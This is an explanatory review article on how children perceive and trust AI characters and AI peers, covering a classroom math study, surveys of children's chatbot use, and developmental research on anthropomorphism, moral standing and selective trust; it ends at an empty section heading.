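# AI agents as peers in children's social groups: how children respond, and what disclosure and design should require

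## AI characters and where children meet them

An AI character is a conversational AI system with a name, a personality and a manner of speaking. Children (anyone under 18) now talk with AI characters in video games, classrooms, group chats, toys and phone apps. Some of these characters play a teacher or a helper. Others, called AI peers, play a fellow child, a classmate, a teammate or a friend. Psychologists want to know what children think an AI peer is and how much it can influence them. Designers and lawmakers have to decide what it may do and what it must disclose. Most of the evidence comes from studies of one child alone with one machine, often a robot that predates today's language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and similar products.

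In early August 2025, 24 American children aged 11 to 14 attended a five-day mathematics camp on a university campus. On the third morning they worked in twos and threes, with one computer per group and two AI teammates, Alice and Bob, on the screen. The children knew that Alice and Bob were software, and the camp's advertisement had invited them to help design "AI buddies". One problem in the program began with 1,001 pennies in a row. Every second coin is replaced with a nickel, then every third coin with a dime, then every fourth with a quarter, and the task is to find the total value. *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample conversation in which a message under Alice's name suggests starting with the quarters, and one under Bob's name agrees and says there are 250 of them.

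### How an AI character works

The same language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, produced both Alice's and Bob's lines. A language model on its own has no name and no fixed level of skill at mathematics homework. It continues whatever text it receives, so the program creates Alice by sending the model a written description of her, called a persona, along with the conversation so far, each time it needs a reply. The researchers wrote Alice as the weaker student, who changes course as soon as someone objects, and Bob as the stronger one, who changes course only when given a good reason.

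A model given only a persona might solve the problem at once, which would make it an unconvincing student. So the teacher and the researchers prepared a verified solution to each problem, and the camp's software made an altered copy for each character. This copy, which Lyu and colleagues call the peer schema, contains misunderstandings typical of a middle-school student. In the pennies problem, 333 coins turn into dimes, but 83 of those later turn into quarters, which leaves 250 dimes. A student who forgets the second step will count too many dimes, and so will a character whose schema omits it. When a child points out a mistake to a character such as Alice, the program corrects the schema, and the character's later messages follow the corrected version.

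The program built a fresh schema at the start of each collaboration. Many companion apps instead have persistent memory, which stores what a user said and feeds it back to the model in later conversations. There are educational reasons to want this. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, Şahin argues that systems for children should build a profile of each child's age, language ability and prior knowledge, so that their help suits the child. The same kind of memory lets a character ask on Tuesday about the quarrel a child described on Monday.

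Alice and Bob had no voice. A toy or game character adds speech recognition, which turns the child's words into text, and speech synthesis, which turns the reply into sound. It also has a drawn avatar or a plush body. The software that produces the reply from the text stays much the same.

Software talking with one child can answer every message, but in a group it needs a rule for when to speak. At the camp, one component predicted from the conversation who should speak next. If the answer was a child, the program waited, and if the child stayed silent past a set interval, an AI character took the turn. Alice and Bob could also answer each other, though the researchers capped how often, to keep the two from taking over. Another component tracked which of five stages the group had reached, from agreeing on what the problem meant to checking the answer, and steered the characters toward remarks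 that suited that stage. These rules settle social matters as well as technical ones. If the interval is short, a child who thinks slowly loses the turn to the software.

### What makes someone a peer

Developmental psychologists mean more by "peer" than a person of the same age. Jean Piaget, in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), contrasted cooperation among equals with the one-sided respect children have for adults. Willard Hartup later called these horizontal and vertical relationships. A parent or teacher has more knowledge and power than the child. Another child has roughly the same amount of both, so the two have to work out who goes first and what is fair. A peer relationship therefore requires similar age and standing, give and take, and the ability to refuse or be hurt. The last condition is especially important because a playmate can walk off, and a child who wants the game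 to continue has to take that into account.

Alice is not a peer in age, because it has none. Its designers can only imitate equal standing by having Alice give wrong answers when the program contains the right ones. The children did not ask for an equal either. When Lyu and colleagues had them design their ideal AI peer, they wanted one that was good at mathematics but openly deferential. They also wanted to control when and how much it spoke, and a human classmate held to both terms would be closer to a servant.

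An AI character comes closest to being a peer in give and take. It can accept a correction, offer a hint and ask a question back, but it doesn't need the child's help. Explaining the dimes to Alice gives a child practice in explaining, which may be very useful in a mathematics lesson, but it doesn't help someone the way explaining them to a struggling friend does.

Developers can design a character to refuse, as with Bob, who held out until a student gave a substantive justification. But they also decide how stubborn Bob is, and the child can always close the window. A language model can also easily produce what a hurt child would say. But after a child is cruel to Alice, she will not avoid that child at lunch or complain to the others, and the child will meet the same Alice the next day unless a developer has arranged otherwise.

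"AI peer" describes how adults present a character. Lyu and colleagues use the term for an AI agent that adults introduce as a fellow student who contributes ideas and shares responsibility for the task. An AI tutor diagnoses what a learner lacks and teaches it. A tool carries out a request, and people don't expect it to comment on anything else. A companion chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, a description close to the wording of California's law.

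These roles are hard to separate because the same model can fill all of them. Şahin suggests reminding children that they are talking to a "tool", but calls such systems "learning partners" in the same essay. Children also mix the roles. In a survey for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), one child wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend," although its maker sells ChatGPT as a general assistant.

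### The settings

Adults introduce **AI classmates** to children. At the camp, the research team and a certified mathematics teacher did this. Alice and Bob received only typed text, so they missed anything the children said aloud to each other. The adults' introduction identified them as AI, since their names did not. AI classmates are still found mostly in research settings. An earlier system, PeerGPT, put a language model into children's design groups as a moderator or a participant, and had problems with timing and authority.

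**Game characters.** A game's studio decides whether to add an AI character, and everyone who plays gets it. In May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to *Fortnite*, a shooting game popular with children. A squad could recruit the character, which then answered players aloud with lines generated by Google's Gemini model. Such a character can respond to what a player says into the microphone and to events in the match. Players can easily tell that Darth Vader is not another child, but it would be much harder to tell whether an invented teammate with an ordinary player name was one.

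**Assistants in group chats.** One member of a group can bring in an AI for everyone. Snapchat, which allows users aged 13 and over, opened its assistant My AI to everyone in 2023, and users could bring it into a chat with friends by typing its name. Meta's assistant in WhatsApp also had to be summoned, and Meta said it could read only the messages that mentioned it or that users chose to share with it. In the group chats that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2025, however, the model follows the whole conversation and uses context to determine when to reply. Of the five settings, this one has the clearest labeling, because the assistant appears under a product name. It is also the setting where the children present are least likely to have all agreed to the AI's presence.

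**Talking toys.** Parents buy these toys, which reach the youngest children. Şahin notes that toys have lowered the age at which children first interact with artificial agents. In 2025 the American company Curio was selling plush toys with a chatbot inside for children from the age of 3. Some toys listen only while the child presses a button. Others listen whenever they are switched on, so they also pick up siblings and visiting friends. A toy usually speaks when spoken to. Any written notice that it contains AI is on the box or in the parent's app, where a 4-year-old cannot read it.

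**Companion apps.** Children usually find these apps on their own. The apps process everything a child writes and may store it. They answer every message, and some also send unprompted messages to draw the user back. AI labels tend to be a line of small print near the chat, beside a character with a face, a name and a life story. Age limits have changed quickly. Character.AI, where users talk with characters that other users have written, admitted Americans aged 13 and over until November 2025, when it closed open-ended chat to everyone under 18.

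General-purpose chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), but many younger children use them anyway. In a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, 36% of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as had 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds.

### How many children, and for what

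That question, like many others, grouped chatbots with companions, so its results don't distinguish children who check fractions from children who talk about a bad day. Other surveys come closer to separating these uses, but what they measure depends heavily on their wording. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked teenagers whether they ever used a chatbot and then whether they had used one for each item on a list, including "casual conversation" and "emotional support or advice". The *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* survey asked "How often do you use AI for...?" and gave no companion apps as examples in its definition of AI.

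Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) asked teenagers about "AI companions", gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, and told them that ChatGPT or Claude could also count if they used it as a companion. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that Gallup asked young people in 16 countries about using AI as a companion, but its sample includes people as old as 22. Only *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) measured use directly, through a monitoring app that parents had installed on their children's devices.

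| Source | Sample | General use | Company or personal talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers, 13–17, Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 64% use chatbots | 16% casual conversation; 12% emotional support or advice |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | 1,204 US children, 9–17, March 2026 | 67% have used chatbots | Of those who use AI: 40% practice conversations or social skills; 37% discuss feelings or personal problems |
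| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers, 13–17, April–May 2025 | Outside the survey's scope | 72% have used an AI companion |
| Gallup, in Gault | About 16,000 people, 15–22, 16 countries | 82% have looked up information with AI | 33% have used AI as a companion |
| Maheux and colleagues | 6,488 US children, 4–17, Sept. 2024–April 2025 | 31.9% used any generative AI app; 25.2% ChatGPT | 2.7% PolyBuzz; 2.0% Character AI |

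The 72% figure is the best known but the least useful for judging friendship, because it includes teenagers who tried a companion only once. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) quotes the definition the teenagers saw: "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want." The survey's examples included chatting about one's interests and role-playing with characters from a favorite show. Frequency of use is more informative. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 52% used companions at least a few times a month and 13% did so daily. Gallagher's *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction* (2025) notes that about one in three had used them for social interaction and relationships.

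Even the two narrower surveys give different figures. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 37% of AI users discuss feelings or problems with AI, which is about 32% of all the children sampled. Pew's figure for emotional support or advice is 12%. Some of the gap may be real growth over the half year between the surveys, but more of it probably comes from the questions. Discussing a personal problem is a wider category than getting emotional support, and a "how often" scale includes children who did it only once. The 37% includes 14 points from children who do it less than once a month, while 13% of AI users do it weekly or more. When children in the survey were asked whom they would turn to first with their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

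Measured use appears lower still. Maheux and colleagues list seven apps that are marketed for companionship and had at least ten users each. Their user counts add up to 423, so at most 6.5% of the children in the sample used any of them, and fewer if some children used several. This is likely an undercount, because the method relied on typing for the companion apps and so missed spoken conversation, and because a child who confides in ChatGPT was counted only as a ChatGPT user. The families were also a convenience sample of people who had chosen to monitor their children, and the data end in April 2025.

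Measured use varied widely. The median user spent 0.18 minutes a day on these apps, about eleven seconds, while the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours. The share of children who used them at all rose with age, from 5.6% of those aged 4 to 7 to 50.4% of those aged 15 to 17.

Most American children have probably used a general chatbot by 13. Somewhere between one in eight and one in three seem to have talked to one about something personal, and a much smaller group seems to do so often. Most young users do not seem to enjoy chatbots much. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey, only 11% of teenage users said they enjoy AI "a lot", the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium in the survey. Parents are unaware of some of this use. In the Pew survey, 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

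All of these figures describe children's use of chatbots they chose themselves. A 10-year-old could spend the afternoon with a friend's talking toy, or with a game character a teammate recruited, and still truthfully answer no to nearly every question.

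## What kind of thing children take an AI character to be

Surveys count the children who talk with chatbots but rarely cover what the children think they are talking to. Developmental psychologists have studied that question for decades, mostly with robots. They ask children about the thing's animacy (whether it is alive and what it has inside) and its mind (whether it can see, know, feel or choose). Many also ask about its moral standing (whether it would be wrong to hurt it). They score these answers separately because children often combine them in ways that adults find odd.

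Imagine Mina, a 6-year-old who has played for a week with a plush fox that runs on a language model.

| Question | What it measures | Mina's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fox alive? | Animacy | No |
| Does it have a heart inside, or batteries? | Animacy, through internal parts | Batteries |
| Can it hear you? | Perceiving | Yes |
| Does it know your name? | Knowing | Yes |
| Can it be sad? | Feeling | Yes, a little |
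| Could it decide not to talk to you? | Choosing | Yes |
| Is it okay to hit it? | Moral standing | Not okay |

Mina has not concluded, as an adult might, that only living things can be sad. Before she met the toy fox, everything she knew that could be sad was also alive, so she never had to decide whether sadness requires life. The fox sometimes tells her that it is sad. Several of her other answers about it are right. The toy responds to her words and stores her name, so in an ordinary sense it hears her and knows what she is called. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as feelings, intentions or consciousness to something that is not human. A researcher who measures it by adding up Mina's yes answers will count some accurate answers as anthropomorphism.

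### Gears inside, and perhaps a mind

*Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots* (2023) reports what 44 three-year-olds and 45 five-year-olds in Canada and the United States thought was inside a robot. Over a video call, each child saw pictures of Nao, a robot with arms, legs and a face, and Dash, a round, one-eyed robot that rolls along the floor. They also saw an unfamiliar animal, such as a tapir, and an unfamiliar device, such as an espresso maker. A white square covered part of each picture, and the experimenter asked whether a biological part, such as a heart, or a mechanical part, such as gears, belonged there. Each item came up four times, so a child who guessed would choose the mechanical part twice on average.

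On average, the 5-year-olds gave mechanical parts to the robot Dash 3.27 times out of four and to the robot Nao 3.16 times, nearly as often as to the device (3.38). The 3-year-olds did slightly better than chance on the animal and the device but only at chance on both robots.

The same children also answered yes or no to whether each item could talk, had feelings, could think and was alive. On average, the 5-year-olds said yes to 1.93 of the four questions for Nao, about what guessing would produce, and to 1.42 for Dash. Their answers about whether either robot was alive were at chance. Children's choices of parts for Nao had almost no correlation with their interview answers (−0.02).

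A 5-year-old can therefore say that Nao has gears inside and still credit it with thoughts. Calling these children's answers "at chance" may be misleading, though. If each child had answered the four questions by coin toss, the scores would have had a standard deviation of 1.0, but for Nao it was 1.50. Many of the children probably leaned firmly one way or the other, either from conviction or from a habit of giving the same answer. They also judged each robot from only a video of about eight seconds, in which it moved toward a ball or away from it, and no child talked with one.

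In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) showed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 short videos of the humanoid robot Nao and two machines that many children have at home, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and the robot vacuum Roomba. Children who said that a machine could feel pain, for instance, then said whether it could do so a little, a medium amount or a lot, which gave a score from 0 to 3. The researchers used factor analysis to find questions whose answers rose and fell together across children, and identified three groups. "Experience" covered hunger, pain and fear, "Mind" covered thinking and knowing good from bad, and "Moral Treatment" covered whether it was okay to hit the machine or yell at it.

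The children associated getting upset with pain and hunger in Nao, which has a body, but with thinking in Alexa. They seem to have treated Alexa as something that might have a mind and moods but no bodily feelings such as hunger. A character on a screen has more in common with Alexa than with Nao, so the Alexa result may be more useful for understanding AI peers.

The scores were low. On Mind, Nao averaged 1.19, Alexa 1.06 and Roomba 0.66, where 1 means "a little bit". Alexa, a plain gray cylinder that answers questions, scored about as high as Nao, a robot with a face. On Experience, Nao averaged only 0.83. When the researchers asked whether each machine was more like a person or a computer, children of every age answered, on average, that all three were more like a computer.

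The children were more likely to say that Nao and Alexa could have chosen not to cause harm than that they caused it on purpose. In one story, Nao hurt someone's toe while walking; 7% said it did so on purpose, and 82% said it could have chosen not to. For a remark by Alexa that made someone cry, the figures were 24% and 79%. People judge a careless classmate in roughly the same way, as someone who meant no harm but should have taken more care.

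The families lived around one university town, and nine in ten of the main caregivers had a college degree. The interviews took place around 2020, before ChatGPT was released. The children watched Alexa answer a man's questions instead of asking their own.

### Talking with a language model

*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 23 American children, aged 5 and 6, who made up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda whose lines came from GPT-4. Each child had three sessions of up to ten minutes, one with Fluffo, one with a parent and one with both. A researcher checked Fluffo's lines before a synthetic voice read them out. Afterwards, the children answered sets of five yes-or-no questions about Fluffo and about the parent.

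Fluffo averaged 4.44 out of 5 for knowing and learning, 4.00 for seeing and hearing, 3.71 for imagining and 3.57 for feelings. Parents scored higher on every set of questions, from 4.57 to 4.95. The researchers dropped the questions about wanting and intending because more than half the children's answers were missing, so the study does not measure choice.

These scores look far higher than Alexa's. Conversation, Fluffo's face, its invented home in the mountains and the children's young age may all be part of the reason. The method probably raised the scores too. Children could not answer "a little", and nobody asked them the same questions about a lamp or a toaster, so we can't tell how often they would have said yes about any object.

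During the sessions the children wore a cap that shone near-infrared light into the front of the head to track oxygen in the blood, an indirect sign of brain activity. Eighteen children gave usable recordings. The researchers looked at the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which people use to work out what someone else is thinking. On its right side, children who thought Fluffo was more able to see and hear showed more activity than other children when they were alone with it (a correlation of 0.68) and less when the parent joined in (−0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that these children worked harder to read Fluffo's intentions, and that they had less of this work to do when a parent joined in.

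The data don't fully support that interpretation. The session with both partners always came last, so the children may have grown used to Fluffo by then. The researchers also measured each session against the average of all three, which means a high value in one session tends to bring a low value in another. The two correlations are therefore partly the same finding. Children with more activity while alone with Fluffo also reported feeling more scared at the end, but hardly any children were scared, with an average rating of 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4.

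### Why a chatbot seems to have a mind

Psychologists often explain anthropomorphism with a three-factor theory that Nicholas Epley and colleagues published in 2007. The first factor is knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they draw on that knowledge first when something unfamiliar behaves a little like a person. The second is the wish to understand and predict, since calling a machine stubborn is a quick way to guess what it will do next. The third is the wish for company, which makes lonely people more likely to treat an object as a companion. At the mathematics camp, Alice's name could have prompted children to draw on their knowledge of people, and a child trying to work out what would change Bob's mind was acting on the wish to understand and predict.

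Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, applied the theory to 35 studies published between 2022 and August 2025. In 19 studies, they found features that suggest a person, such as the word "I", an accent or a life story. One chatbot played Noel, a 12-year-old with low vision. In 16 studies, the chatbot offered friendly company, which they link to the wish for companionship. In 14, it adjusted its help to the child, which they link to the wish to understand. This last link is doubtful because the theory holds that people imagine a mind to cope with uncertainty, so a chatbot that leaves the child less uncertain should make the child less likely to imagine one.

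Jayathilake and Ma add a fourth driver, conversation, which the theory does not cover. In ten studies, children anthropomorphized characters that looked nothing like people, including an emu, a tree and a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that conversation can be enough to make children anthropomorphize a character, and that giving a chatbot a machine-like face may do little to prevent it. Alexa's high Mind score supports this conclusion. Children's responses to the trees and emus are weaker evidence, because children know talking animals and trees from stories, and many of these characters also had voices, drawn faces or moving bodies.

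Children also explain a chatbot's failures in human terms. In the reviewed studies, some decided that a silent chatbot was tired, hungry, scared or dead.

Eight of the 35 studies describe children who know that a chatbot is a machine but still treat it socially, which Jayathilake and Ma call "dual consciousness". In one of their examples, a child says that humans programmed the chatbot and then asks for its favorite color. That question alone is weak evidence, since a child may ask just to see what the machine will say. Adults also prompt such questions, as Kim and colleagues did when they introduced Fluffo. Two studies offer better evidence, because children in them explicitly described a chatbot as something people made that can still think for itself.

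The review counted papers, not children, so eight studies out of 35 does not mean that eight in 35 children think this way. Most of the studies lasted one or a few sessions, and 28 used OpenAI's models.

### A third category, a habit of saying yes, or a game

Mina's fox doesn't fit well into either of the two usual categories, living things and artifacts (things people make). In *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011), the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues proposed that robots and other machines with a personality may belong to a new basic category of being. Weisman (2022) writes in *Extraordinary entities* that, if they are right, today's adults may go on treating social robots as exceptions, while children who grow up with them will form a third category, perhaps "social technology", that seems as ordinary to them as "animal".

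Weisman doubts that robots are so unusual, since plants, germs and spirits don't fit neatly on either side of the line, and people had to make sense of plants and spirits long before robots existed. Weisman separates what kind of thing something is from which causes explain its behavior. People explain a friend's bad mood by psychological causes, such as disappointment, and by bodily ones, such as hunger or lack of sleep. With a robot, they use the psychological causes and leave out the bodily ones. On this account, Mina doesn't need a third category for the fox. She counts it as a machine and uses what she knows about minds to predict what it will do.

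We cannot tell from these studies which view is right, partly because of how researchers worded their questions. Flanagan and colleagues asked whether a machine was more like a person or a computer, so children who thought it was something in between had no way to say so. The children who described chatbots as human-made but able to think for themselves come closest to using the new category that Kahn and colleagues proposed. However, Jayathilake and Ma found no such descriptions among children aged 12 and over, and if the new category were lasting, adolescents should use it too.

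Questions can also make children seem to hold beliefs they don't. In *How do young children deal with hybrids of living and non-living things*, Saylor, Somanader and colleagues (2010) cite an earlier study in which every question was about something true of people, such as having a heart or knowing things. Three-year-olds said yes to 95% of these questions about a robot, but also to 73% of them about a computer. Saylor and colleagues therefore mixed in questions about machines, such as whether the thing has wires inside or can be turned on. They showed pictures of two humanoid robots, a girl and a camera to 36 children aged 3 and 4. The 4-year-olds tended to group the robots with the camera, while the 3-year-olds' answers varied more.

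Preschoolers' habit of saying yes probably inflates many of the scores they gave, including Fluffo's. It cannot explain why children rated Alexa above Roomba on Mind but not on Experience, because a child who says yes to everything would give both machines high scores on both.

Severson and Carlson (2010) asked whether children who attribute minds to robots are pretending, as a child does when feeding a doll without expecting it to grow. Jayathilake and Ma lean toward pretense as the explanation for chatbots and describe a willing suspension of disbelief. An interview can't easily distinguish a child who believes the character has a mind from one who is playing along, since both say yes when asked. A choice that requires the child to give something up is a better test.

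### Is it wrong to hurt it?

*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) reports three studies with 415 children in all. In the first, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard two stories about Drew, who was described to each child as a boy, a robot or a toy bear. In one story another boy pushes Drew to the ground, and in the other he calls Drew a mean name. On a scale from 0 to 3, the children rated the robot's hurt at 2.40, compared with 2.78 for the boy and 2.04 for the bear. They wanted nearly as much punishment for hurting the robot (2.43) as for hurting the boy (2.58), and much less for hurting the bear (1.56). Adults who heard the same stories rated the robot's hurt at only 0.76, about the same as they rated the bear's.

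The bear's score is a reason for caution. Some of the children may have been following the logic of a story in which a character called Drew gets hurt.

In the second study, 148 children aged 5 to 10 judged whether it was okay to do these things to each of the three. They found it more acceptable to mistreat the robot than the boy, and the gap was wider among older children. Children's beliefs about whether a target could be hungry or afraid predicted these judgments better than their beliefs about whether it could control itself or tell right from wrong.

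In the third study, being kind meant giving something up. Each of 151 children, also aged 5 to 10, received four tokens and could keep them to exchange for a prize or give some away. They made this choice separately for a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock. They gave the rock fewer tokens than the boy or the robot, with no reliable difference between those two. Children who thought a target had more of a mind also gave it more tokens.

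Pretense alone is a poor explanation for why children would give up part of a prize. But some children also gave tokens to the rock, and all the children decided in front of an experimenter, which may have made them more generous. The robot was a human-shaped cartoon, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

In *Empathy or Utility*, Zhang and Xu (2025) randomly assigned 80 children aged 4 to 8 to tell a story with either a human or an AI partner, then asked how people should treat that partner and why. Children in both groups said that people should treat it well. Those paired with a human cited the person's needs and feelings, while those paired with an AI wanted to keep it working and denied that it had feelings or physical needs.

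This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose 5- and 6-year-olds gave Fluffo 3.57 out of 5 for feelings. The age ranges differ, the characters probably differed too, and children may answer more carefully when asked for reasons than when given a list of yes-or-no items. Flanagan and colleagues heard both kinds of reason from 10-year-olds. One said that yelling might break the microphone sensors, and another said that the robot would "actually feel really sad".

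A child's statement that it's not okay to hit a machine is therefore weak evidence that the child grants it moral standing, unless someone asks why. In Flanagan and colleagues' study, the Moral Treatment score was about the same for all three machines, at nearly 2 out of 3, even though the children credited Roomba with almost no capacity to suffer. Many of them may have objected to hitting it because it is expensive. Politeness is no better as evidence. The children in Jayathilake and Ma's review often said "please" and "thank you" to chatbots, while some teenagers in one of the studies deliberately abused theirs.

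### How the answers change with age

In most of this research, older children attribute less of a mind to machines than younger children do. In Flanagan and colleagues' sample, the Mind score fell by 0.16 points with each year of age, and the Experience score fell by 0.18 to 0.25, depending on the machine. From about age 8, children began to say that a machine has to do what its program makes it do, but until about 10, most still said it could have avoided harming someone.

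Between the ages of 5 and 10, the children in Reinecke and colleagues' studies became much less willing to say that a robot could be hungry or afraid, but only somewhat less willing to say that it had self-control. This decline seems to continue in adolescence. In an earlier experiment that they describe, children watched an adult mistreat a robot, and 15-year-olds were less likely than 9- and 12-year-olds to see it as having a mind and a moral claim on others.

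Part of this change has nothing to do with technology. Jean Piaget observed that young children first treat anything active as alive, then anything that moves, and by about 9 or 10 only living organisms, according to the summary of his work in *The Re-Enchanting Machine* (2026). Moral concern also narrows. *Becoming speciesist* (2025) notes that children place more moral value on animals than adults do, so a child who stops worrying about robots may be growing less concerned about everything that is not human. Experience with machines could also matter. Flanagan and colleagues found no effect of it, but their measure was crude, because parents reported only which of four types of device the child had encountered.

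These studies also compared children of different ages at one point in time, so they can't separate the effect of age from the effect of when a child grew up. A 10-year-old in 2020 had fewer talking machines around in early childhood than a 4-year-old did. *The Re-Enchanting Machine* hypothesizes that constant contact with responsive AI could change how children learn to tell minds from machines, but notes that long-term evidence is lacking.

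Least is known about how preschoolers understand chatbots. Jayathilake and Ma report that only children aged about 7 and over recognize a chatbot's statements such as "As an AI language model" as disclaimers. They base this on two studies and found little research on children under 6. It is unclear whether such a disclaimer would change what a 4-year-old thinks is speaking.

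## When children believe what an AI tells them

Children can regard a character as a machine and still believe what it tells them. Psychologists study this belief as selective trust, meaning how children use cues such as past accuracy to choose which informant to believe. In the classic experiment, which *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes, a child watches two informants name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The child then decides which one to believe about something new.

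Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman published a study in 2020, described in *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020), on how children respond to robots that give right and wrong answers. Sixty 3-year-olds watched videos of a woman sitting between two small Nao robots. When she asked the robots to name familiar things, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear, one named them all correctly and the other got them all wrong. The children then saw unfamiliar objects, such as a blobby piece of plastic, and a researcher asked which robot they would ask for the name. The robots then gave each object two different names, such as "gobi" and "danu", and the children said which they thought was right. They tended to favor the robot that had been right before.

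### Keeping score

A calculation shows why this is sensible. Suppose that Mina, the 6-year-old with the plush fox, watches the two robots and at first knows nothing about either. She treats every level of reliability from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right) as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After a robot has given *n* answers, *s* of them correct, her estimate of the chance that its next answer will be correct is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

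Each robot's estimated chance of being right starts at 1/2. After four correct answers in four, the purple robot's estimate is 5/6. After none in four, the orange robot's is 1/6. If the robots make their mistakes independently, the chance that purple is right about the new object and orange is wrong is 5/6 × 5/6, or 25/36. The chance of the reverse is 1/36. So when the two disagree, purple's answer is 25 times as likely as orange's to be right. The 3-year-olds also tend to favor purple, though they don't do this arithmetic.

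Mina can tell whether her fox is right about a teddy bear only because she already knows what one is. When she asks it how whales sleep, she can't check the answer, and a language model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. If she ignores answers she can't check, they don't change her estimate of the fox's reliability. If she counts every answer that sounds right as correct, her estimate rises even when the fox is wrong. If the fox gets seven out of ten questions right, someone who checked would estimate its reliability at 8/12, or 67%, while Mina, having noticed no errors, would estimate it at 11/12, or 92%.

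Young children seem to give credit for informative answers even when they cannot check them. In an experiment in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, one character made true but uninformative statements, and another gave information that the children could not verify. Children preferred to learn from the informative character, on some measures at age 4 and on all of them by 5. Favoring the more informative speaker is reasonable with people, who often say less when they know less, but a chatbot can give a detailed answer whether or not it has the relevant information.

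Teenagers have the same difficulty with unfamiliar subjects. In *Deception detection in educational AI* (Salem and Sumi, 2024), 22 Japanese students aged 14 and 15 heard ten short talks from Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Eight of the talks were deceptive, including one about people in Suriname eating penguins for dinner, and most of the students believed them. The researchers had scripted the talks to imitate a language model's errors, and the students could not question the robot. No human teacher gave the same talks, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the robot made them more believable.

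### Accurate machines and inaccurate people

Brink and Wellman repeated their experiment with 47 other 3-year-olds and two faceless machines that used the same robotic voice. These children could tell which machine had been accurate but did not consistently trust it afterwards. In the first experiment, children who credited the robots with more ability to think and decide were more likely to favor the accurate one. Brink and Wellman concluded that when a machine seems to have a mind, young children monitor its accuracy as they would a person's.

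Later results support this only in part. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) paired each of 180 Chinese preschoolers, about 4 years old on average, with a voice assistant, a robot or a person that gave either accurate or inaccurate information. The children's trust in the voice assistants depended on how accurate the assistants had been, as it did with the robots. Brink and Wellman's faceless machines spoke only after a hand pulled a string, so perhaps the difference was their lack of conversation rather than their lack of a face.

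Geng and colleagues also found that the children trusted people who had been wrong. Li and Yow's *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more* (2024) found a similar pattern among 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore. The younger children trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot, but the older ones did not. The two groups were divided at the median age, about four and a half, according to Neuroscience News' *Kids’ Trust in Robots vs Humans*.

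In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (Baumann, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), Canadian preschoolers chose between a competent robot and an incompetent human. The 3-year-olds had no preference and the 5-year-olds preferred the robot (Huang, 2023, *Preschoolers and competent robot*), and a truck-shaped robot did about as well as a humanoid one. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) found a similar pattern when the informants did not speak. The 3-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human, while the 5-year-olds based their choice on accuracy.

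Stower, Kappas and Sommer also tested the reverse case, an accurate human and an inaccurate robot, in an online study of 111 children aged 3 to 6. The children preferred the names given by whichever had been right. When both had been right, they tended to prefer the robot's.

### When a reliable partner starts making mistakes

A chatbot usually gives a mix of right and wrong answers. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) came closer to this mix with an online word game for 168 American children aged 4 to 7. Each child played with a human or a Nao robot, shown on prerecorded video. In each of eight rounds, the partner picked one of three made-up names for an object, the child chose a name, and a bell or buzzer signaled who was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

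In the first round, about 61% of the children followed their partner, human or robot, although they knew nothing about it. Guessing would have produced 33%. After the partner's first error, between 57% and 68% still followed it, depending on the condition. After the second error, between 25% and 43% did so in five of the six conditions, which is no better than chance. In the sixth, where a human partner had gloated about giving the wrong answer, 7% did.

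Mina's formula gives a partner with four right answers and two wrong ones a reliability of 5/8, which is still a good reason to follow it. The children stopped following their partner sooner than that. The formula assumes that reliability stays fixed, but the children may well have concluded that something about their partner had changed. Young children can therefore withdraw their trust quickly, though in this case a buzzer sounded after every error.

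Older children in the sample were more willing to follow a robot that apologized for its mistakes than a human who did the same, with odds about three times as high. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that these children see a person's apology as good manners but a robot's as sincere. If so, a character that apologizes after every error could keep a 7-year-old's trust without becoming more accurate.

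### Voice assistants and chatbots

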